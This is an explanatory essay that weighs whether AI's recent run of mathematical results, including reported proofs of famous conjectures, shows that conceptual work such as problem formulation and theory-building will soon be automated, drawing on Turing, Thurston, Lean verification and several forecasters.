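# Whether AI progress in mathematics and philosophy shows that conceptual work will be automated

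## What conceptual work is and what the argument claims

Conceptual work is research that produces a question, a definition, a framework or an argument, which has to be judged mostly by means other than experiment or formal proof. Most philosophy is conceptual work. So is much of mathematics and theoretical science, though there it tends to be overlooked in favor of the theorems and measurements it made possible. Whether AI will automate this work became a practical question in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems went from solving school competition problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Over the same period, language models began to write fluent philosophy. Some people infer that AI will soon do conceptual work too, and that humans therefore gain little by doing it now. This matters to anyone choosing what to work on for the next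 few years, including researchers on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

### The stages of research

The stages of research are easier to separate in mathematics than in most fields. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes six that repeat in a loop. In discovery, a mathematician observes a pattern and proposes conjectures to explain it. Problem solving means proving or disproving a conjecture, or computing an answer. Verification means checking that the solution is correct. Understanding means seeing why the proof works and which idea in it is new. The last two stages are communication and then application to other problems.

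Liu's "discovery" covers several kinds of work. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, distinguishes creating and selecting questions from developing the theories and definitions for approaching them, and says both must happen before anyone can look for answers. Its example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes. Before Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a kind of dynamics that describes how such objects change.

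A posed problem is a question precise enough that one can judge a proposed answer right or wrong. The answer may be a proof or a counterexample (a single object that shows a general claim is false). Problem formulation means turning a vague puzzle into a posed problem worth solving. Theory-building means creating definitions and frameworks that make many problems easier to state, connect or solve, as Thurston and Hamilton did. Problem formulation and theory-building both require research taste, the ability to judge which questions, definitions and approaches will prove fruitful before the results are in.

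Conceptual work also continues after the proof. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) lists the stages that follow: checking, readable exposition, acceptance by other mathematicians, and finally a slow stage in which people restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and work the result into the textbooks. Tao rates theory-building as at least as significant as problem solving, and expects AI to affect problem solving most.

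Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, say much the same about conjectures and definitions, and add that they have no concrete proposal yet for testing AI on either. Both rounds of their project therefore measure what AI systems can do once a mathematician has posed the problem. Posing the problems also took work, since most questions in the first round were lemmas (small intermediate results) that the mathematicians had to identify as the crucial steps in larger projects.

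### An example: Turing's definition of computation

In 1928 the logicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann said that the main problem of mathematical logic was to find a method for deciding whether any given formula of a basic logical system is provable. The problem is still known by its German name, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem.

Logicians shared an informal understanding of "method" here, but nobody had defined it exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, to get the result in a finite number of steps. The informal understanding would have been enough if someone had found a decision method, because logicians would have examined it and agreed that it was one. But proving that no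 method exists requires an exact definition, because the proof has to cover every possible method.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied the missing definition. Turing began with a clerk doing sums on squared paper, who can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and be in only a limited number of states of mind. Each elementary step changes one symbol or moves the clerk's attention to a nearby square, and perhaps changes the clerk's state of mind. Removing the inessential details leaves a machine with a paper tape and a finite number of internal conditions. For each condition and each symbol under the machine's reader, a table specifies what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which condition comes next. Turing proposed that a procedure is effective if some machine of this kind can carry it out.

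Because the definition makes every table finite, Turing could code a table as a whole number and give that number to another machine as input, which allowed programs to operate on other programs.

After that, the theorem's proof is short. The version now in textbooks concerns the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give a four-step proof in one paragraph of *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*

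1. Suppose that some program H gives the correct answer for every program p and every input x: either "p halts on x" or "p does not halt on x".
2. Use H to build a new program q. Given any program p, q first runs H to find out whether p halts on its own code. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, q stops at once.
3. So, for every p, q halts on p exactly when p does not halt on p.
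4. Now let p be q itself. Then q halts on q exactly when q does not halt on q. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

The halting argument does not appear in Turing's own paper. Stephen Kleene published it in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Turing's machines print digits and are meant to run forever. He proved, in about a page, that no machine can tell which machines print infinitely many digits, and he used this to show that the *Entscheidungsproblem* has no solution.

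The conceptual step came before all four steps, when Turing identified effective procedures with what his machines can do. No proof could establish that identification, because the idea of an effective procedure was informal. Turing wrote that all arguments for the definition are, in the end, "appeals to intuition". Step 4, by contrast, adapts its self-reference from a device that Georg Cantor had used in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets.

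Turing gave people a reason to believe that his definition was the right one, which exactness alone did not do. Alonzo Church had published an exact definition a few months earlier, built on repeated substitution of symbols, and Turing proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions. Yet Kurt Gödel, by Church's own account, thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and seems to have been persuaded only after seeing Turing's.

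The line between defining and proving is still not perfectly sharp. Turing supported his definition partly with theorems, which showed that it agreed with other definitions and that his machines could compute large classes of numbers. Theorems also exposed a fault. Turing had defined a computable number as one whose digits a machine can print one after another. Hamkins and Nenu point out that under this definition there is no general procedure for adding two such numbers, because a carry from arbitrarily far along can change the first digit. Turing noticed the problem and published a correction, and the modern definition uses ever closer approximations instead of digits. People test a definition by what they manage to do with it, so they can't test it as soon as it is proposed.

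### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Most of the formal proofs relevant here use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. The user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code. Automated routines called tactics help fill in the steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks the result. According to the Lean manual, the kernel does nothing except check proofs, so users have to trust only a small part of the system. De Moura, quoted in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), thinks mathematicians like Lean mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met.

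The kernel certifies that the statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the code. It doesn't check whether the statement is the one people care about, and the Lean manual says the check is valuable only if it is. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down a complicated formula, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, and the result may have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. A user can even redefine the whole numbers.

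One safeguard is that Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, has statements of several famous conjectures that its maintainers have read and judged faithful. Another is a tool called comparator, which confirms that a submitted proof proves exactly the statement that someone wrote down beforehand. Both rely on a person having got the statement right. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and Liu reports that critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

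Faults in the software are a smaller concern. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus proof look checked in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers have since patched it.

In Turing's case, Lean can check steps 1 to 4 once "program" is defined as "Turing machine", but it cannot check that Turing machines are what Hilbert and Ackermann should have meant by a method.

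### Conceptual work in AI alignment

Alignment research has its own version of the split. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) counts experiments and the work of adapting existing fields such as machine learning to alignment as applied research. Conceptual alignment research asks what it means for an AI system to have safe goals and how anyone could know that it has them, questions that neither experiment nor proof settles. One branch, agent foundations, studies idealized agents mathematically and philosophically in order to understand and align advanced AI. It was long the main focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the comments under adamShimi's post, the institute's Rob Bensinger explains that the branch began when researchers there tried to sketch how one might align a very capable system and immediately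 ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals. He compares them to someone who wants to design a good chess program while still confused about whether chess is computable at all. The researchers hope for something like what Turing did for "method". adamShimi cautions that the mathematics is only a tool for clarifying the underlying idea, and that a formal model can look more like progress than it is.

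### The argument in steps

The argument that AI will soon take over such work has five steps.

1. AI has gone quickly from school problems to major open problems in mathematics.
2. AI writes competent philosophy.
3. Conceptual work draws on the same abilities.
4. So AI will soon automate conceptual work.
5. So conceptual work that humans do now has little lasting value.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about what AI has done so far. For premise 1, Liu's chronology puts sixteen months between gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. "Competent" in premise 2 is harder to define, since philosophy has no agreed answers to grade work against.

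Premise 3 links the record to the forecast. People will find it easier to accept if they hold anti-exceptionalism about philosophy, the view that philosophy is a science like others and makes progress by similar methods. A version of step 5 already circulates among mathematicians. Liu's list of attitudes, which he calls caricatures, includes a camp that believes AI has superseded human mathematics entirely, so that doing it by hand wastes time and resources.

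People commonly dispute one of two steps in the argument. Those who think that posing good problems is a different ability from solving them reject premise 3. On their view, a system might prove any conjecture it is given and still be poor at finding conjectures worth proving.

The other reply is that AI advances fastest where a machine can check the answers. Developers can train a system on verifiable rewards, which a program computes automatically, for example by checking a final answer or running a proof through Lean. Many mathematical problems allow this, but there is no such check for a proposal like Turing's. Someone who gives this reply can grant premise 3 and still resist step 4, particularly the word "soon", because fast progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress where no check exists. How poor a guide it is depends on transfer, the improvement on one kind of task that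 comes from training on another.

Neither reply addresses the move from step 4 to step 5, which assumes that work loses most of its value if a machine could have produced it a few years later. Someone could accept everything up to step 4 and still reject this assumption, for instance by arguing that people will need some of the concepts beforehand to judge what the machines produce.

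## The case that AI will soon do conceptual work

People who expect AI to take over conceptual work rarely claim that it does such work well today. In *The short age of dragon riders*, the theoretical physicist Antoine Tilloy (2026) begins by conceding that it doesn't. He writes that since about August, the public models have been stronger than most theoretical physicists, himself included, at most technical tasks, such as long calculations and proofs. But he says they lack research taste, and are worse than the best researchers at coming up with good questions and finding a way out of a dead end.

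Tilloy then calls this situation "unlikely to persist". Models that learn from automatically checked tasks can improve beyond the human data they started with. The laboratories' internal models are already a generation ahead of the public ones. Computing power keeps growing, and he estimates that this growth is enough for two more generations without any new idea. Current models already help design their successors' training. He thinks the process that closed the earlier gaps is still running and will close this one too, though none of his reasons is specific to taste.

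In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in 2026 he would have said this was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

### The record since July 2025

Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. The table starts in 2025, and its last column shows where each question came from.

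| Date | Result | Origin of the question |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The contest's organizers |
| February 2026 | First Proof, round one: ten research problems, no official scores | Research mathematicians |
| May 20, 2026 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart | Paul Erdős, 1946 |
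| June 2026 | First Proof, round two: best system 6 or 7 of 10 | Research mathematicians |
| July 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 |
| August 2026 | Results on ten major open problems | Existing open problems |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values | Clay Mathematics Institute's prize list, 2000 |
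| October 6, 2026 | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, with results on 372 problems | About 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| October 14, 2026 | First Proof, round three: best system 9 of 10 | Research mathematicians |
| November 20, 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 |
| November 23, 2026 | Proof of Valiant's conjecture, on the limits of algebraic computation | Leslie Valiant, 1979 |
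| November 24, 2026 | Exact exponent of matrix multiplication, which fixes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices | Open since Volker Strassen's faster method of 1969 |
| Early December 2026 | Three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's covering conjecture | Hugo Hadwiger, 1957 |
| December 4, 2026 | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Descends from a question Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 |

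First Proof provides the most controlled figures. Anyone could enter its February round, and the organizers did not grade the answers. Howlett (2026) describes the results as mixed in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, with the companies' internal efforts far ahead of their public models. For the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues ran the systems themselves. In April they had tried the problems on leading models, none of which solved any of the ten used in the round. Thirty specialists then refereed the June answers without knowing which system had written them. At least one system solved seven of the ten.

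The best entrant in June was ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls models many times and has them check one another's work). Howlett puts its score at six or seven, depending on a few borderline proofs, and that of OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro at four or five. In October, according to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each at least two more than in June. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the other entrants' results. MerLean solved four problems. Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which ran on a model that anyone can download, solved none.

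*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October rounds because the problems and the scoring changed. Solving two more problems out of ten would be weak evidence of progress by itself. But the organizers also allowed longer solutions in October (up to 12 pages, up from 8), and the cost of running OpenAI's model on all ten problems fell from $117 to $36.

The companies' own results are harder to interpret because the companies chose what to try and what to publish. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the August solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices. Noam Brown of OpenAI said at the time that the company had also tried other major problems and failed. It had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute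 offers $1 million each. A month later it had solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. Patel says this took 88 hours, and Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that it took 10,000 AI systems and cost $15 million.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to one internal model and counted 63% of the 372 published results as full solutions. That comes to about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements rather than searching for a single exception.

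One October result came close to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function can equal zero. The model showed that a strip of fixed width contains no zeros, where mathematicians had known this only for a region that keeps getting thinner. In Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says a human would have won a Fields Medal for it, "no questions asked". About six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Two organizations confirmed the proof the next day.

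Anthropic published Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture, with about 73,000 lines of Lean, three days after the Riemann proof, as the blogger therandomarchivist notes in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*. In early December, researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove that eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex body can cover it, according to Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026).

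OpenAI's December 4 result concerns spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that such a space can differ from the standard sphere in its smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports that Alpöge had obtained similar results at Anthropic and decided not to publish them. If the two companies reached their results independently, OpenAI's result probably doesn't depend on one lucky run.

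### Predictions about what AI could not do

Many people who know mathematics well did not expect AI's progress in it. One inference is that nobody should trust the next claim about what AI can't do. After AI produced unexpected results in cryptography, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that anyone who lists the only things AI will ever do is "reasoning from a bad premise".

Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who has followed the field closely, told the research group Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as a middling or easy olympiad problem. He said the models had not really succeeded where a problem required creativity, and he doubted that they raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. In 2025 he offered 3-to-1 odds that AI would not be able, by 2030, to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable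 to that of human experts, but he now expects to lose that bet.

Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were further off. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 as the date of an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Prediction markets also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds of being solved.

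Some of these misses are weaker evidence than others. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the superforecasters may have been unlucky rather than wrong. Litt's bet still has years to run. Tao's guess was off by 24 years, but he had predicted the broader trend much better. In December 2025 he told Live Science, for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and settle thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. OpenAI's October release came ten months later.

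Some skeptics were right, too. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win olympiad gold could do anything a human can do. Sanderson thought it would be one more benchmark. Patel's extrapolation from mathematics to everything else was wrong, and in their 2026 interview, *Grant Sanderson*, he reminded Sanderson of his answer and called it wise and correct.

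### Whether anything separates solving from posing

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, wrote in August 2026 that people who believe AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories are "bound to be disappointed" (*Math after AI*, on the blog Windows on Theory).

Barak doesn't argue for this at length, but he explains why the record consists of solved problems. Solving an open problem is the easiest way to show that work is both new and interesting, which is partly why mathematicians prize it. It is also a straightforward way to convince people who doubt that AI can do research. On this account, companies have published solutions because they make good demonstrations, and a shortage of AI-made theories is weaker evidence about what AI can do than it might seem.

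Litt sees a continuum between applying a well-known technique and developing a new one, since a new technique is arguably a hundred old things put together. He considers time one ingredient of research, because he rarely solves a problem through a sudden brilliant idea and has to live with it for months first. In the interview, he named long tasks as the biggest obstacle for AI, in mathematics as elsewhere. He would not be surprised to see models do high-quality mathematical research once they could do software work that takes a person six months, though he allowed that time might not be the only ingredient.

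Systems have moved some way along this continuum. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did best on problems resembling published results and often skipped the hardest step by calling it standard. But one system solved a problem about random processes by a new method that impressed the referees. In November, the AI entrepreneur Amnon Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used on Valiant's conjecture. Shashua has an AI company to promote, and judging whether the recent proofs contain new ideas requires a closer look at them.

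According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, solving it requires building some theory, so the proof would be evidence about AI's ability both to solve posed problems and to build theory. The first version of the proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, and mathematicians could not yet say what ideas it contained. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

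The argument still has a gap, because both ends of Litt's continuum are ways of attacking a problem that somebody has already chosen. Turing's definition of a method doesn't fit on it, since his achievement was to say what the problem was. A system could progress from old techniques to new ones without showing that it can tell which questions deserve an answer. Barak's claim also gives little support to the word "soon", because it is about what AI is *inherently* unable to do. Someone can agree that no such limit exists and still think that good problem formulation is decades away.

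For now, AI is much better at some stages of the work than at others. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it often does in minutes what would have taken him hours. He says the job includes coming up with ideas for theorems, proving them, writing and reorganizing, and he finds AI still pretty bad at some of these. His estimate implies that each piece of work takes about two thirds as long as before, so AI has removed only about a third of the labor.

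### Mathematics as a preview of other fields

Patel thinks AI's progress in mathematics shows what will happen in other fields, starting with AI research. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees, but points out that AI still solved a Millennium Prize problem. If it can do that without being able to ask powerful questions, he argues, fields that rely less on this ability should be automated faster.

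Patel argues that AI research is such a field. Mathematicians want to understand mathematical concepts, and they care about many conjectures mainly because an answer might lead to a new theory. Inventing group theory, for example, mattered more than any single count of points in a plane. AI companies care whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the resulting model smarter, and Patel says deep learning has needed little new theory in the past decade and a half. Answering thousands of well-defined questions would therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. AI research also benefits from the persistence and very wide knowledge of neighboring fields that AI has shown in mathematics. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that know so much did not connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. He now thinks they do so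 routinely in mathematics.

He also cites evidence from inside the companies. The evaluation group METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI. Anthropic reports that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

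Patel expects that once AI does AI research, a single year will bring as much progress as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6. GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3, so he expects the systems that follow such a year to be better at everything, including what today's systems do badly.

In a reply to the essay, Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define a metric before it can be improved. She thinks most of the work is turning fuzzy concepts into measurable targets that a system can't game. Her objection implies that AI research has a conceptual part after all. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

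The relativity test would be a real test of conceptual work, and a model that passed it would make Patel's case much stronger. But the test depends on people already knowing which theory the model should reach, so nobody can set the same kind of test for a concept that no one has come up with yet.

Unlike the others, Patel's argument doesn't require skill at solving problems to become skill at posing them, so it doesn't need the premise that conceptual work draws on the same abilities as proof. But the mathematical record then supports only the claim about AI research. The later steps depend on the expectation that general progress will also bring taste. Patel himself describes progress so far as uneven, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos.

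### Which predictions actually failed

The inference from past errors depends on what the forecasts were about. Tao's forecast of 2050, the superforecasters' estimate of 10% and the low odds on prediction markets all concerned problems that mathematicians had stated precisely long before any AI system tried them. So did every result in the table, and even where AI chose the whole approach, a person or an institution had supplied the question.

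Litt's bet comes closer to conceptual work. He has to judge whole papers against the best of 2025, and a paper can be among the best because it asks a new question or introduces a good definition. If he loses, that will be some evidence about conceptual work, though how much will depend on whether the winning papers answer old questions or raise new ones.

Another partial exception is Tao's remark in June 2025 that AI lacked a mathematical "sense of smell", the intuition that something in an argument is off. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* reports his examples, which were noticing that one has taken a wrong turn and sensing whether a way of splitting up a problem looks promising. His remark is now at least partly out of date, because it is hard to see how a system could find a long proof of a famous conjecture with no sense of which approaches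 are worth pursuing. But Tao was describing the judgment needed to solve a problem that has already been posed, and Tilloy still sees a weakness there. He says the public models do worse than the best researchers once they reach a dead end.

Claims about whether AI can formulate problems have been neither refuted nor confirmed, since even First Proof's organizers have no way yet to test them. Ord makes one such claim. Nakanune.ru quotes another from the Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov, who says that AI only solves problems people have set and that nobody yet knows whether it can formulate its own. The lack of a test helps explain why the refuted predictions are all about solving posed problems. The induction from those predictions therefore includes hardly any evidence, for or against, about AI formulating problems.

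OpenAI recently published a model's proof about Boolean circuits, the networks of logical operations that computers are built from. After publication, outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that the proof settled a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set, according to fraza.ua's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which cites *New Scientist*. The model did the mathematics, but people did the separate work of recognizing its significance. This is only one case, and a model might have noticed the same thing if someone had asked it to look.

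So the record doesn't establish that AI will soon do conceptual work, but it weakens one common reason for thinking it won't, which is the assumption that AI will reach the deepest and most difficult work last. AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most difficult and prestigious problems in mathematics, while it still couldn't do jobs that are much easier for people. Difficulty for humans is evidently a poor guide to the order in which AI acquires abilities. Anyone who expects conceptual work to stay human for decades needs another reason, such as the lack of a way to check it.

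AI models can also improve at research problems with little warning. In February the public models did poorly on First Proof's research problems, and by October one of them solved seven of ten for $36. If research taste improved at a similar rate, a researcher who judged the models hopeless at it one year could be wrong the next.

AI that can solve problems also makes formulating them more valuable, for as long as people remain better at it. Someone who turned a vague puzzle into a precise problem used to face years of work on the answer, often with no result. They can now give the problem to a machine, which helps even at October's success rate, when most attempts failed. The finished proofs also give people more to work with. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 groups of October results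 could do all sorts of new things with them. He adds that people could leave the understanding to AI as well, if they were happy to.

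## The case that posing problems is a different ability from solving them

The view that mathematics mainly produces understanding, with theorems partly a by-product, is much older than the AI proofs. Its best-known defender was William Thurston, whose geometric ideas prepared the way for the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he rejects a popular picture in which the structures, axioms and important questions are given, and a mathematician only has to find a path from the axioms to the answers. This picture doesn't explain where the questions come from. It also suggests that mathematicians have a quota of theorems to fill, whereas Thurston would measure their work by whether it helps people think about mathematics more clearly. He compares the mistake to that of computer beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have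 no use for the list.

Thurston's evidence comes from his own career. As a graduate student he began proving major theorems about foliations, which are divisions of a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others to stay out, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thinks plenty of approachable questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from and left other people little credit to earn. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he published theorems more slowly and put most of his effort into explaining the concepts, in notes he mailed to about 1,200 people. That field thrived, and other mathematicians found their own proofs of his main theorem.

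This is Thurston's own memory of two fields, and he had a stake in the matter. He was answering a paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn accept much of what he says about communication, but complain that he avoids the question of what proof is for in the written record. Proof checkers have since made it easier to keep that record reliable, but they don't help anyone understand it.

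### A theorem that was easy once the definitions were right

David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, applies Thurston's view to AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he describes the theorem he ranks as his second best, from an old preprint in algebra. Its proof takes a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory, and the preliminaries are even easier, since they mostly repeat a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general axioms. Stating the theorem was easy too. The hard part was sensing that "something like" it ought to exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to express, with most of the innovation in two definitions.

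Bessis never submitted the preprint to a journal. He made his reputation by using one of the definitions to prove a classical conjecture in his field, although he considers the definitions the better mathematics. He argues that rewarding only theorems worked for the profession because a hard theorem was evidence of something less tangible, the discovery of a new concept. He compares solving a big conjecture to a cryptographic proof of that discovery. People find proofs so difficult that they could reach such a theorem only by patiently building concepts first. If a machine can reach it some other way, the theorem is no longer evidence of a new concept.

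Part of this argument may be circular. Looking for the right definitions can be a way of looking for the proof, so it isn't surprising that little work remains once someone has them. An outsider also has to judge Bessis's definitions by their results, namely the conjecture he solved and a 700-page book that adopted his language.

### A concept that outgrew its problem

The bridges of Königsberg, described in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025), are a clearer case because the whole argument fits in a paragraph. The city had seven bridges connecting four pieces of land, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Many tried and failed, but each failed walk ruled out only one route and revealed almost nothing about the others.

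Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land partway through the walk must also leave it, which uses up two bridges. So at most two pieces of land, those where the walk starts and ends, can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four had an odd number, one with five and the others with three each, so no walk could cross every bridge exactly once.

Mathematicians now call the number of bridges at a piece of land its degree, and they call a diagram of points joined by lines a graph. With these words they could ask questions that nobody in Königsberg had asked and that make no sense in terms of walks, such as how the numbers of points (V), lines (E) and enclosed regions (F) are related when a graph is drawn on a surface. For a connected graph on a sphere, V − E + F is always 2. The corners, edges and faces of a cube, for example, give 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. On a surface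 with g holes, a graph that cuts the surface into simple patches gives 2 − 2g, so mathematicians can find the number of holes by counting points, lines and regions. This link between counting and shape helped to open up the field of algebraic topology.

Thurston's example is the word "group", which replaced a long description of a system of substitutions that had certain properties. He isn't sure the word gave experts new insight, but he says it made their insights much easier to pass on.

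### Why posing might be a separate ability

Someone solving a problem can stop once they find a proof or a counterexample, but someone inventing a framework has no such fixed target. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) points out that no rules limit the objects a mathematician may create, and that a framework is never finally correct in the way a proof is. When Bessis had only a feeling that "something like" his theorem was true, neither Lean nor a colleague could have checked whether an attempt was right.

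People have to use a framework for a while before they can judge it, as they did with Turing's definition of a computable number. According to Physics World, a good framework keeps turning up in different branches of mathematics, and other mathematicians adopt it. Thurston's geometrization conjecture, which says that every three-dimensional space has a certain geometric structure, went against thirty years of trends in topology. He recalls that topologists took a while to see what it meant and what it was good for, so a panel of experts might have rated it poorly in its first year. Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, sees this as a difficulty for training AI. A model trained to rank definitions will learn an existing standard of quality, but the value of a new notion depends on whether people can build on it, which nobody knows yet when the model ranks it.

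The delay affects only some of the virtues Asvin G. lists for a good concept. While still working on the original problem, a solver can see whether a concept makes each step more informative and whether it breaks a hard problem into parts that can be checked separately. Other virtues, such as opening up new questions or connecting distant fields, usually take much longer to see.

Choosing a question also requires knowing what one wants to understand. The beginner who printed out the primes had a precise question and got a correct answer, but was still disappointed. Collas similarly argues that counterexamples stop people from going in a wrong direction but don't show them where to look next.

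This last consideration is weaker than the others as an argument about what AI can do. People can tell a machine what they want to understand, and it may learn a field's interests from the literature. Experiments could test whether it can learn research taste that way. Collas concedes that he knows of nothing that prevents a system from proposing its own definitions, though he thinks someone would still have to recognize the good ones. He also defines "understanding" as human understanding. By that definition, no machine can produce understanding without people, however well it chooses its questions. But this follows from the purpose he gives mathematics and doesn't limit what the machine can do.

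### Benson-Tilsen's narrower category

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues against confident forecasts that human-level AI is less than ten years away. In the comments on *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, his dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski, a reader asked whether AI's solutions to open problems, including two of Erdős's, had changed his mind. He answered "very little", adding that the solutions were hard to evaluate. He thinks "doing math research" is a poor category to reason with, much like "programming", which covers both adjusting a user interface and inventing a new algorithm. He says that thinking of a new concept that mathematicians then find interesting is a narrower achievement than proving something nontrivial for the first time. If so, a system could prove many new theorems without ever coming up with such a concept.

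The condition that mathematicians find the concept interesting is essential, because new definitions are easy to make up. For example, anyone can call a number "tidy" if its English name has a prime number of letters, but mathematicians would have no reason to use that definition.

Benson-Tilsen also distinguishes first-hand ideas from copied ones. An idea can be first-hand even if others had it before. He thinks children largely work out for themselves what a chair is, and then attach the word to the concept. He doubts that language models do this. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking lots of concepts directly from a model's reasoning and using them in further theory. But he allows that even his narrower category may be too broad, because some interesting concepts might be found without much general intelligence.

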